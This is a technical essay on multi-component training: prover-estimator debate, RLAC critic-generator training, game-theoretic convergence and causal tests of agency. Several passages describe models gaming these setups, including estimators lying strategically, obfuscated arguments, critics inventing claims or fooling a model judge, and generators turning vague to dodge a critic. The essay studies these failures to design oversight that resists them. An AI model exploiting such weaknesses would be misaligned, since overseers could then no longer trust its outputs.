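Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. A prover answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator only has to give probabilities that the claims are true:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is right.
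2. The prover states whether this estimate is too low, too high or about right, and supports its claim with a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the main claim.
4. If the prover called the old estimate too low, it earns the new probability minus the old one, times a scale factor. If it called the estimate too high, it earns the reverse.
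5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the new probability.

The prover also earns a small initial reward, proportional to the probability that the estimator assigned to the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns, so the game is zero-sum.

The scale factor depends on a number ρ that measures how fragile the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ·ε. The last round has a scale of 1, each earlier round's scale is the next round's divided by ρ, and the initial reward has the smallest scale. Later rewards are larger so that an estimator cannot gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

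### One debate with numbers

Suppose the prover truthfully claims that a drug works. It supports this with three sound studies, and the claim holds if at least two of them are sound. ρ is 1.5 for this argument. With one round of subclaims followed by a human check, the scales are 0.44 for the initial reward, 0.67 for the round and 1 for the check.

The table shows the prover's average reward against three estimators. In the last row, the estimator pretends that flaws come in pairs. It gives each pair of studies a 0.2 chance of being unsound together, so each study has a 0.6 probability of being sound and the main claim has a probability of 0.4.

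| Estimates for the claim and for each study | Initial reward | Round | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (honest) | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 and 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Both lies let the estimator keep some of the initial reward but make it lose more later. In the second row its two estimates are inconsistent, and in the third they are consistent but the human check contradicts them.

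This protection disappears if the argument is more fragile than the designers assumed. Suppose a true claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, and the scales stay the same. The estimator can then gain by falsely rating the main claim at 0 and each subclaim at 0.9, as if exactly one were false. These estimates are consistent, so the honest prover earns only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at the human check, compared with 0.44 when the estimator is honest.

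The same estimates are the right response to an obfuscated argument. If exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and the prover doesn't know which, it can pick a subclaim and say that its estimate is too low. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

Designers can protect the honest prover by setting ρ to 10, but this lowers the scale of the initial reward from 0.44 to 0.01, so the training signal is much weaker when arguments are fragile.

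### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results for a debate with d rounds of subclaims. First, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, provided that its argument is ρ-stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to

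(share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. This second result holds even for fragile and obfuscated arguments.

Together they imply that if the prover is the leader and the estimator is the follower, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at any equilibrium. The follower's best response gives the leader an objective the designers want, as in a GAN with a perfect discriminator.

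The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the average over many questions, so the judge can still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate.
- The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.
- Many honest arguments are fragile. A mathematical proof, for instance, fails if any step fails. A claim with many independent pieces of evidence can meet the stability condition, but the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent.

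Another limit, and the most important for joint training, is that the proof builds the estimator using the true answers. It repeatedly finds a way the prover could tell the estimates from the true answers, then corrects the estimator. Nobody can do this for a question that is too hard to check. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but ordinary training would have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator stays close to its best response.

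*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees for the worst case as well as the average case. It also concerns incentives rather than whether training can find the honest strategies.

### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. Both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with separate weights. Each debate began with the claim that one multiple-choice answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

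Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned in every iteration from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's verdict of 0 or 1. The prover learned by reinforcement in every fifth iteration. It was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither component clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve, although the larger one trained for four days.

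Guan and Hou write in their summary that the agents converge to degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative debates. The measurements support uninformative debates better than exploitation. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. The prover had also barely changed in training, so it had not learned to exploit the estimator.

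Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium do not ensure that gradient-based training will reach that equilibrium. The theorem does leave open whether training will reach it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise argues that research on supervising AI through debate should focus on learning.

However, the experiment is weak evidence that the incentives caused the failure. The estimator's task was easier than it would be under the protocol, because it received a verdict on every subclaim instead of only the last. Reducing the Brier score with these labels is ordinary supervised learning, and the estimator's best response is to report the true probability whatever the prover does. If a small model cannot learn even this from noisy labels and incoherent subclaims, the experiment has not yet created the conditions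 in which the prover's incentives matter.

The researchers acknowledge that their models and computing power were limited and their debates were short, and they did not measure obfuscation. They propose training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, then testing the prover against a frozen copy. A failure after those steps would be much stronger evidence for their conclusion.

### RLAC: name one flaw and check it

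*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has produced clearer results, with a simpler game and a check on every error the critic claims to find. It is designed for outputs that must meet many requirements at once. For example, a biography should contain no false facts, and a program should handle every possible input. Checking every fact in a biography takes a lot of work, and testing a program on every possible input is impossible.

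A generator writes an output, and a critic names one requirement that the output probably fails. An external validator checks the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. Training then makes each model's successful outputs more likely relative to its unsuccessful ones.

Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. An output is fully correct if the smallest value of R over all requirements is 1. The critic searches for this minimum, so the training problem is

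max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(a, c)]

Against a perfect critic, the generator's expected reward is the probability that its output has no flaws. This matches what the designers want, but it doesn't reward partial progress. Suppose 10 of the 30 facts in a biography are wrong. A critic that picks a fact at random finds an error a third of the time, and if the generator corrects nine of the errors, this falls to one time in 30. A perfect critic finds an error in both versions, so the generator's expected reward doesn't change. An imperfect critic can therefore be more useful early in training.

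For biographies, the critic must quote a short claim and give the number of the sentence that contains it. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. Without the first step, the critic could win by attributing to the generator a false statement it never made.

In one example, the untrained critic wrongly denied that the subject of a biography was a prominent scholar. After training, it pointed out that a prayer service she had led took place in a church hall, not in a mosque as the biography stated.

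For programs, the critic proposes a test input. The validator runs both the generated program and a reference solution on this input and counts a difference in their outputs as a flaw. Another model wrote the reference solutions, and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. These tests contain errors, so the outside standard is imperfect.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts RLAC to questions about social situations, where neither kind of reference is available. One model serves as both generator and critic, and a frozen copy of it serves as the validator. The method still checks that a quoted claim comes from the response, but a model again judges whether the claim is true, and the critic might learn to fool that model.

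### Results

Wu and colleagues trained on 120 biography subjects and tested on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with ArmoRM, a fixed model that gives each text an overall score. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 0.653 to 0.889 with RLAC, 0.867 with FactTune-FS and 0.723 with ArmoRM. RLAC used about 77,000 checks, compared with about 439,000 for FactTune-FS.

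The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, including two altered versions of RLAC. One has a critic that does not learn, and the other replaces the validator's verdicts with random ones.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 |
| FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
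| RLAC with a fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| RLAC with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

Over three further sets of runs with this model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, so RLAC's lead does not depend on one lucky run. FactScore produced both the training verdicts and the test scores. This could favour methods that train on its verdicts, but both RLAC and FactTune-FS do so.

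The gains on programming were smaller. RLAC raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct model's average over a set of standard benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 percent. A method that used the dataset's fixed tests reached 55.9, and one with a learned reward model reached 55.3. RLAC used 2,000 training problems, while the other methods used about 22,000.

Wu and colleagues conclude that both the validator and a learning critic are essential, but the evidence for the validator is much stronger. The improvement in accuracy disappeared when the validator's verdicts were random. A fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than a learning one, though the difference is within the usual variation between runs.

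Training against the learning critic preserved the biographies' content, whereas the generator trained against a fixed critic included fewer correct facts than the untrained model. The reward made this possible because it penalizes false statements but not omissions, and a vague biography gives the critic fewer claims to challenge. The generator also learned to avoid the fixed critic's habitual objections. By late in training, about 81 percent of the claims the fixed critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60 percent for the learning critic.

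The programming results support the same conclusion. Over three rounds, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent, while the learning critic's stayed above 39 percent. On the HumanEval benchmark, the generator reached 92.1 percent with the fixed critic and 93.3 percent with the learning one, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

These fixed critics did better than the frozen critics of Kenton and colleagues, which were no more helpful than having no critic. The validator is a likely reason, since it kept mistaken objections from lowering the generator's reward. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

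### Honest accusations without a common interest

In RLAC, the critic gets no reward for a false accusation as long as the validator is right. But it also gets no reward for reporting that an output is flawless, so it always accuses. Prover-estimator debate goes further by making the truth the estimator's best report against an honest prover, but this works only if the argument is stable enough. RLAC doesn't need that condition because it checks every accusation directly, but each flaw must be simple enough to check in one step.

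Neither check gives the components a common interest. In both designs one component's gain is the other's loss, and a small model of RLAC shows what the check changes instead. Suppose a biography makes two claims, which are correct with probabilities a and b, and the critic challenges the first with probability y. The generator's expected reward is

y·a + (1 − y)·b

and the critic's is 1 minus this. The cross terms in the potential test have opposite signs, so the joint update has no potential. Yet the generator's slopes are y for the first claim and 1 − y for the second, and neither is ever negative. Whatever the critic does, training never pushes the generator to make a claim less accurate. With a judge that the critic can fool, a slope could be negative, and the generator could learn to abandon a true claim because objections to it succeed.

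Steady progress also requires that the generator can improve both claims at once. If limited capacity forces a and b to add up to 1, correcting one claim makes the other worse. The critic then switches to the weaker claim, the generator follows, and the two circle around a = y = 0.5, even though the critic's claims are checked against an outside standard.

To give the critic and the generator a common interest, designers have to change the critic's reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic only if it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on the feedback, and the revision improves on that weakness. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) bases the rewards of both a generator and a verifier on whether the final output is correct, although the two rewards differ in detail. Unlike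 RLAC's critic, which is rewarded only when the generator fails, the critics in these designs can be rewarded when the generator's work improves.

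## Which loss structures give joint training a single objective

Whether a composite trains toward one objective depends on its cross terms, which measure how each component's parameters change the slopes of the other components' losses. The table sorts the cases by these terms and applies when all the components are still learning and none learns much faster than the others.

| Loss structure | Case | Single objective in training? | Typical behaviour |
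|---|---|---|---|
| Common loss | ReMA's planner and worker, apart from the format terms | Yes | Settles, but possibly where only a joint change would help |
| Different losses, interactions of the same sign | Manager and worker with a mixed reward, near the solution | Yes, if fixed positive weights make the cross terms equal | Settles, or runs away through positive feedback |
| One-way dependence | Manager, and a worker with a reward only for following goals, near the solution | No | Settles without cycling |
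| Interactions that change sign | Actor and critic | No | Depends on the critic's error and the learning rates |
| Opposed losses | GAN, RLAC | No | Circles or spirals |
| Opposed losses with a shared term | CycleGAN | No for all four networks, yes for the translators alone | Translators cooperate against the discriminators |
| Opposed rewards, shared weights | Solver and critic in one network | Only if the matrix of cross derivatives is symmetric | Anything from steady improvement to pure rotation |

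### From two parameters to whole networks

Two components with one parameter each have a common objective whenever their cross terms share a sign, because one weight on each component's loss can make the terms equal. The condition is stricter for networks, since the same two weights must equalize every matching pair of cross terms. If the first component's cross term is twice the second's for one pair of parameters and half the second's for another, no choice of weights can equalize both.

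Adding a third component can also remove a common objective. Suppose three components form a ring, and each one's slope changes by 0.2 per unit of the next component's parameter and by 0.1 per unit of the previous one's. Any two of them have a common objective if the next one in the ring gets twice the weight of the one before it. For all three to have one, this would have to hold all the way around, so the first would need eight times its own weight. They therefore have no common objective, and they spiral slightly on the way to equilibrium. Developers who tested the components only in pairs would miss the spiraling.

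Training code can also suggest a single objective where none exists. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Smooth Markets* that programmers can write any smooth update rule as the gradient of one expression that contains stop-gradients. For two components whose parameters x and y follow the slopes s₁ and s₂, the expression is x·stop(s₁) + y·stop(s₂). Someone reading the code would find one loss and one optimizer, even if the parameters circled forever.

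With a true potential, each parameter can have its own positive learning rate, and small steps will still lower the potential. This matters because popular optimizers such as Adam adjust the rate of each parameter. One-way dependence does not guarantee that different rates are safe. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated a pair with the losses εx²/2 − xy and εy²/2, where ε is small, and added a little noise. With equal learning rates, both parameters settled at zero. When the second component learned at an eighth of the rate, x was still drawn to zero but did not stay there for long.

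This happens because the best x for a given y is y/ε, so a small error in y moves the first component's target a long way, and a slow second component takes longer to correct the error. The same change in learning rate made little difference when the second loss was εy²/2 + xy, which opposes the first. One-way dependence can therefore be more fragile than open opposition, even though it looks harmless in the table.

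### When a follower keeps up with its leader

The picture changes if one component learns much faster than the other. Suppose a leader has parameters x and loss L₁(x, y), and a follower has parameters y and loss L₂(x, y). If the follower always stays at its best response y*(x), the leader's loss becomes

F(x) = L₁(x, y*(x))

This is one function of the leader's own parameters, so gradient descent on F has a single objective, whatever the two losses are. By the chain rule, its slope is

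F′(x) = ∂L₁/∂x + (dy*/dx)·∂L₁/∂y

Ordinary training treats y as fixed and so leaves out the second term, the response term.

In a zero-sum game, the response term is zero. At the follower's optimum, L₂ has zero slope in y, and so does L₁, because L₁ = −L₂. The leader's ordinary gradient therefore equals the slope of F, which is why the generator in the GAN theorem can treat a perfect discriminator as fixed. The same argument works when the two losses are identical, but it fails for the non-saturating GAN, whose losses are neither opposite nor identical.

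In other games, a perfect follower may not be enough. Suppose the leader has two parameters and the loss x₁·y, while the follower's loss is (y − x₂)²/2, so that it copies x₂. Then F = x₁x₂, and its slopes are (x₂, x₁). The ordinary gradient is (x₂, 0), which has no potential, because x₂ affects the first entry but x₁ does not affect the second. To find the missing term, we can differentiate the condition that L₂ has no slope in y, which gives

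dy*/dx = −(∂²L₂/∂y²)⁻¹·∂²L₂/∂y∂x

Real followers are fast at best, not perfect. To find out how fast they need to be, let the leader lower, and the follower raise, the function

V = x²/2 − y²/2 + a·xy

The follower's best response is y = a·x, which gives F = (1 + a²)x²/2. Suppose the follower's learning rate is k times the leader's and both take tiny steps. The spiral disappears once k reaches (a + √(1 + a²))². For a = 1 this threshold is about 5.8, and at k = 100 the pair approaches the origin at a rate within about 1 percent of the rate for descent on F. For a = 10 the threshold is about 400. A faster follower therefore makes training a zero-sum composite more like descent on the leader's objective, but the speed required grows roughly with the square of the coupling a.

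The objective also depends on which component leads. Pfau and Vinyals write both GANs and actor-critic methods as leader and follower problems in which the discriminator or critic leads, whereas in the GAN theorem the generator leads. In the earlier example with two images, a generator that followed perfectly would always produce whichever image the discriminator rated higher. Under the original GAN loss, the discriminator's best choice would be to rate both images 0.5. Every generator would then do equally well, including one that made only image A, so training would have a single objective that no longer rewarded matching the data.

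A critic that led its actor could cause a similar problem. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and action B always gives 0.2. If the critic's training included the response term, the critic would learn to rate B above A, because its predictions are exact when the actor always chooses B. The actor would then receive 0.2 instead of an average of 0.5.

### A game built to solve one objective

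Sometimes a game is only a convenient way to optimize one function. For any x, x²/2 is the largest value of ux − u²/2 over all u, reached at u = x. Minimizing x²/2 is therefore equivalent to a game in which x minimizes ux − u²/2 and u maximizes it. The cross terms of this game are 1 and −1, so it has no potential, and simultaneous training spirals toward zero. But if u is always at its best value, the slope for x is u = x, which is also the slope of x²/2.

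Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, apply this idea to language models. They want to train a model on the distribution of its final answers, whatever reasoning leads to them. Computing the probability of an answer directly would mean adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that ends in it, which is impractical. Their objective for a policy π is

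J(π) = R(ν) + β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here ν is the distribution of final answers, R is a convex function that expresses the goal, and the last term penalizes moving away from the original model π₀. The paper adds a second player, a target distribution q over answers. In the resulting game G(π, q), the policy's reward for an answer z is β·log q(z). The paper proves that J(π) is the maximum of G(π, q) over all q. The policy is thus the leader in a zero-sum game, and its ordinary gradient against the best target equals the gradient of J.

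Suppose the goal is diverse answers, and the model answers A in six of eight attempts and B in two. The best target then gives the rarer answer the higher reward, with −log(6/8) = 0.29 for A and −log(2/8) = 1.39 for B, apart from a constant. If the target stayed frozen, training would keep favouring B even after B had become the more common answer. Recalculating the target after every batch corrects this.

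In their experiments, Mohri and colleagues aimed for consistency instead. They paired each training question with a paraphrase and trained without the correct answers. One version rewards answers that match the most common answer across both wordings, and the other rewards each answer for its average similarity to the rest of the group. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

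| Model | Before training | Most common answer | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 |

On the TriviaQA benchmark, the most-common-answer version changed scores for overlap with the correct answer by less than one point. The similarity version raised them by 0.6 points for Qwen, 5.0 for Llama and 7.8 for Phi-3.

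These results show that the method can be useful, but they do not test the theorem directly, because the most common answer only approximates the best target. This training can also reward a mistake that most attempts share, as can the consistency reward in ReMA.

Convergence also depends on how the players take turns. Alternating exact best responses can diverge even when the game is strictly convex for one player and strictly concave for the other, although Mohri and colleagues state that they converge in any such game. Suppose one player chooses x to lower x²/4 + xy − y²/4 and the other chooses y to raise it. The best responses are x = −2y and y = 2x, so each round quadruples the size of both parameters. If x instead takes small gradient steps while y responds exactly, x descends 1.25x² and converges. The policy in the experiments also learned by gradient steps, which is the safer arrangement.

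### What "zero-sum" leaves open

When two components have separate parameters and zero-sum losses, joint training has a single objective only if the components do not interact. If the losses are V and −V, the cross terms are equal in size and opposite in sign, so positive weights can make them equal only if they are zero. V must then be a sum f(x) + g(y), and each component trains as it would alone. Balduzzi and colleagues describe such a case, a zero-sum game with a potential in which the losses are x² + y² and −(x² + y²).

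With three or more components, calling the game zero-sum doesn't establish whether any two of them have opposed objectives. For example, a planner and a worker that minimize the same loss still share an objective when a dummy player is added to make the losses sum to zero.

### Smooth markets

A more informative condition is that the losses balance within each pair of components. Balduzzi and colleagues call games of this kind smooth markets. Component i's loss has the form

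Lᵢ = fᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ), with gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ = 0

The first term depends only on the component's own parameters. Each g is like a payment between two firms, in which one loses exactly what the other gains. The original GAN fits this definition, as does a population of agents playing a zero-sum game against one another. The paper also lists CycleGAN as zero-sum or nearly so, but its reconstruction loss is not zero-sum, because lowering it benefits both translators.

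Smooth markets behave well because the payments within each pair cancel out of the symmetric part of the matrix in the potential test. Interactions then contribute only rotation, so each component's own curvature determines whether training approaches an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is stable exactly when no component can improve by making a small change on its own, and that training which starts near such a point converges for any positive learning rates. If each component's own returns diminish at large parameter values, the parameters also stay bounded during training. These results assume infinitely small steps and do not automatically carry over to finite ones.

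Even so, smooth markets "do not optimize a shared objective", in the words of the paper, which cites Drexler on this point. They do not minimize the total loss, because the payments between components cancel in the sum, and minimizing the rest would require each component to ignore the others. For example, suppose the first component controls x and has loss −xy, while the second controls y and has loss xy, starting from x = 1 and y = 2. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient step takes the first component to x = 3, which would lower its loss by 4 if y stayed the same. The second component's step takes it to y = 1, which would lower its loss by 1 if x stayed the same. These separate reductions add up to 5, but the sum of the losses is always zero.

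Not every joint update can be described as a common objective plus some conflict. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a general game does not split into a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, which is purely rotational. In a Hamiltonian game, the update's matrix of derivatives is antisymmetric at every point. This forces the update to be a linear function of the parameters, so the rotation is the same everywhere. In neural networks, the strength of the rotation usually varies with the parameters.

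Zhou and colleagues split the update differently, into an approximate potential part and a part that preserves the volume of any set of starting points. If the second part acted alone and kept the parameters within bounds, almost every run would return arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. A developer can therefore still measure how much of an update comes from the potential part, but the remainder need not be simple rotation.

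### No general guarantee of settling

Gradient descent on a single loss converges to a point of zero slope if the loss rises without limit in every direction and meets mild smoothness conditions, and the steps are small enough. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) proved that no reasonable algorithm can guarantee such convergence in games, even in smooth markets with two components. A reasonable algorithm here is one that stops only where every component's gradient is zero and avoids strict maxima, where each component could lower its loss by moving in any direction.

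The proof uses a game with one parameter per component. Both losses rise without limit in every direction, yet the only point where both gradients are zero is a strict maximum. An algorithm must therefore converge to the maximum, stop at a point where a gradient is not zero, send both losses to infinity, or keep moving forever within a bounded region. The first two outcomes are unreasonable. Letcher tested a range of existing methods on this game, including symplectic gradient adjustment and competitive gradient descent, and all 1,000 runs ended in cycles.

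A related zero-sum game makes the mechanism easier to follow. The first component lowers, and the second raises,

V = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

Each component would settle at 1 or −1 without the xy term, but that term makes the two components move in a loop. The squared terms drive them outward near the origin, and the fourth powers drive them back when they are far away, so they never settle. Letcher proved that all the methods studied almost surely fail to converge in this game when their steps are small enough.

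Adding a good solution to a game does not necessarily help an algorithm find it. Letcher altered the first game so that its only point of zero gradient was a strict minimum, but the region leading to it was so small that a reasonable algorithm would almost always miss it.

Even without a potential, training might have a measure of progress, meaning a function that falls at every step until training stops. In both of Letcher's two-parameter games, no continuous function bounded from below can serve as such a measure for a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded.

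Letcher designed these as worst cases. He left open whether such cycles occur in large GANs or multi-agent systems, where the large regions around good solutions might prevent them. The result rules out a general guarantee, but a particular composite could still succeed.

### Selecting whole systems by one score

Developers can add a single criterion from outside the losses. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, in which many copies of a system train in parallel. From time to time, the method replaces poorly performing copies with copies of better ones and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The score used to decide which copies to replace can differ from the losses and does not need a gradient.

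In a small example from the paper, two workers try to maximize 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but one can follow only the slope in x and the other only the slope in y. Alone, each reaches a value of about 0.4. With selection, the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and also slightly changes its direction of update. Together they reach the maximum of 1.2, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

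In the GAN experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 45 GANs on small photographs for a million steps each, with five discriminator updates per generator update. They ranked the GANs by a version of the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes clear and varied objects in the images. Every 5,000 steps, they replaced each GAN in the bottom fifth with a copy of one from the top fifth, including both networks and both learning rates, and then doubled or halved each copied rate. They reported results with a different classifier to avoid judging the method by the score it had selected for.

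| Method | Score used for selection | Score from the other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 45 GANs with the best hand-designed schedule | 6.39 | 6.45 |
| 45 GANs with population-based training | 6.80 | 6.89 |

The gain was about as large under the second classifier, so the GANs had not just fit quirks of the first. But the two scores have the same form, so both could miss the same flaws.

Selection determined which GANs continued, but the generator and discriminator within each GAN remained opposed. Because both networks were copied together, overpowering its own generator did not help a discriminator in the ranking. Selecting each network separately by its own loss would have repeated their conflict at the population level. Selection was also infrequent, with at most 200 chances to replace each GAN in a million steps.

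The same method can set the balance between component rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues applied it to FeUdal Networks, using selection by game score to adjust how much weight the worker gave to following the manager's goals, along with the learning rate and a setting that encourages exploration. With 80 copies per game, the average score on four Atari games rose from 147 to 181 percent of human level. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from adjusting the reward weight.

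Outer selection is now a standard tool. Ray's *A Guide to Population Based Training with Tune* describes a ready-made version in which the user chooses the score. *Optimas* applies the same principle to systems built from language models.

Selection can also shape the rewards themselves. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A win or loss comes too rarely to teach an agent which of its thousands of actions helped, so each agent had its own internal reward, a set of weights on events such as capturing a flag.

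Training worked on two levels. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy to raise its internal reward in matches with teammates and opponents of similar skill. Population-based training replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, adjusting the internal rewards and learning settings to raise the probability of winning. An agent trained only on wins and losses learned nothing, and one with hand-designed rewards stopped improving at a lower level than agents trained with the full method.

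With this outer score, every win for one team is a loss for the other, so the average win rate within the population is always one half. A GAN's image score, by contrast, does not depend on how the other GANs perform, so the whole population can improve on it. Selection tied each agent's internal reward to winning, but it did not give the 30 agents a common objective. In principle, they could have cycled through strategies that beat one another in turn.

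Tests against outside opponents are therefore better evidence of progress than win rates within the population. On maps that neither side had played before, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two experienced human players. After practising against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours, two professional game testers still won only 25 percent of games. Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions, since they responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and the humans took 559. The agents also tagged opponents more accurately, but they still won more often than humans after Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a level similar to the humans'.

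## When the whole can be described as one agent

To judge whether a finished composite acts as one agent, we need a test based on behaviour instead of losses. Researchers have proposed two, both based on what a system would do if the world worked differently. The tests seem at first to give different results for the actor and critic.

### A causal test for agents

Both tests use causal influence diagrams, graphs that represent a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for utilities, the quantities that decisions are meant to increase. Arrows show which variables directly affect which others.

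Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the example of a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so the mouse finds it 70 percent of the time if it chooses right and 30 percent if it chooses left. If the cheese were on the right only 10 percent of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would choose left.

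"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. To apply this definition, the paper assigns every variable a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. In the mouse example, the mechanism for the mouse's decision is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is the slip probability. An experimenter changes one mechanism, leaves a second free to respond, holds the rest fixed, and records whether the second changes.

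Further checks separate goals from means. If the experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the slip probability, so its position was only a means. In the original setting, the mouse would adapt to the cheese's location even though finding cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so finding cheese is the goal.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues likewise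 count reinforcement learning together with its policy as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

A language model with fixed parameters is a harder case, because it can read a description of the change and act on it. Its response can be treated as a new rule or as the old rule applied to a new input, depending on how one draws the diagram.

### Actor and critic: two agents or one?

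In the one-step actor-critic example, an action leads to a state, which determines the reward. The critic rates every action. The actor's utility is the rating of the action it takes, and the critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that rating and the reward.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.6, and the critic rates both correctly. If we swap the rewards but hold the critic's ratings fixed, the actor still chooses A, because its utility depends only on the ratings. If we let the critic adjust, it rates B higher and the actor switches to B. The causal test holds other mechanisms fixed, so it shows that the critic responds to the environment and the actor only to the critic. It therefore identifies two agents with different utilities.

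Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, had doubted whether such diagrams reliably show what a system has an incentive to do. According to Kenton and colleagues, he objected in a private communication in 2019 that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, the state and the reward do not lie on the path from the critic's ratings to its utility, so the standard analysis would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either one, which is clearly wrong in practice.

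Kenton and colleagues reply that the causal test rules out this diagram because the test identifies the actor as an agent too. This explains the error but does not give the right answer, since the standard analysis covers only one agent. They also offer a less detailed diagram that leaves out the critic and has one agent with the reward as its utility. They call this diagram accurate but do not prove it.

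Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, provide the proof. They call a coarse model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if two ways of making a prediction always agree:

1. Change a mechanism in the detailed model, find the resulting equilibria, and translate the outcome into coarse terms.
2. Translate the change into coarse terms first, then find the outcome in the coarse model.

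Each coarse variable must correspond to its own set of detailed variables, but the coarse model can leave some detailed variables out. The two models' predictions must agree when nothing changes and for every change that has a translation. If the detailed model has several equilibria with different outcomes, the coarse model must reproduce them all. A strong abstraction also requires every possible change in the coarse model to correspond to one in the detailed model.

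A group counts as one agent if a valid abstraction represents it as a single decision-maker that responds rationally to some utility. Rationality normally means best response, or choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility with everything else held fixed.

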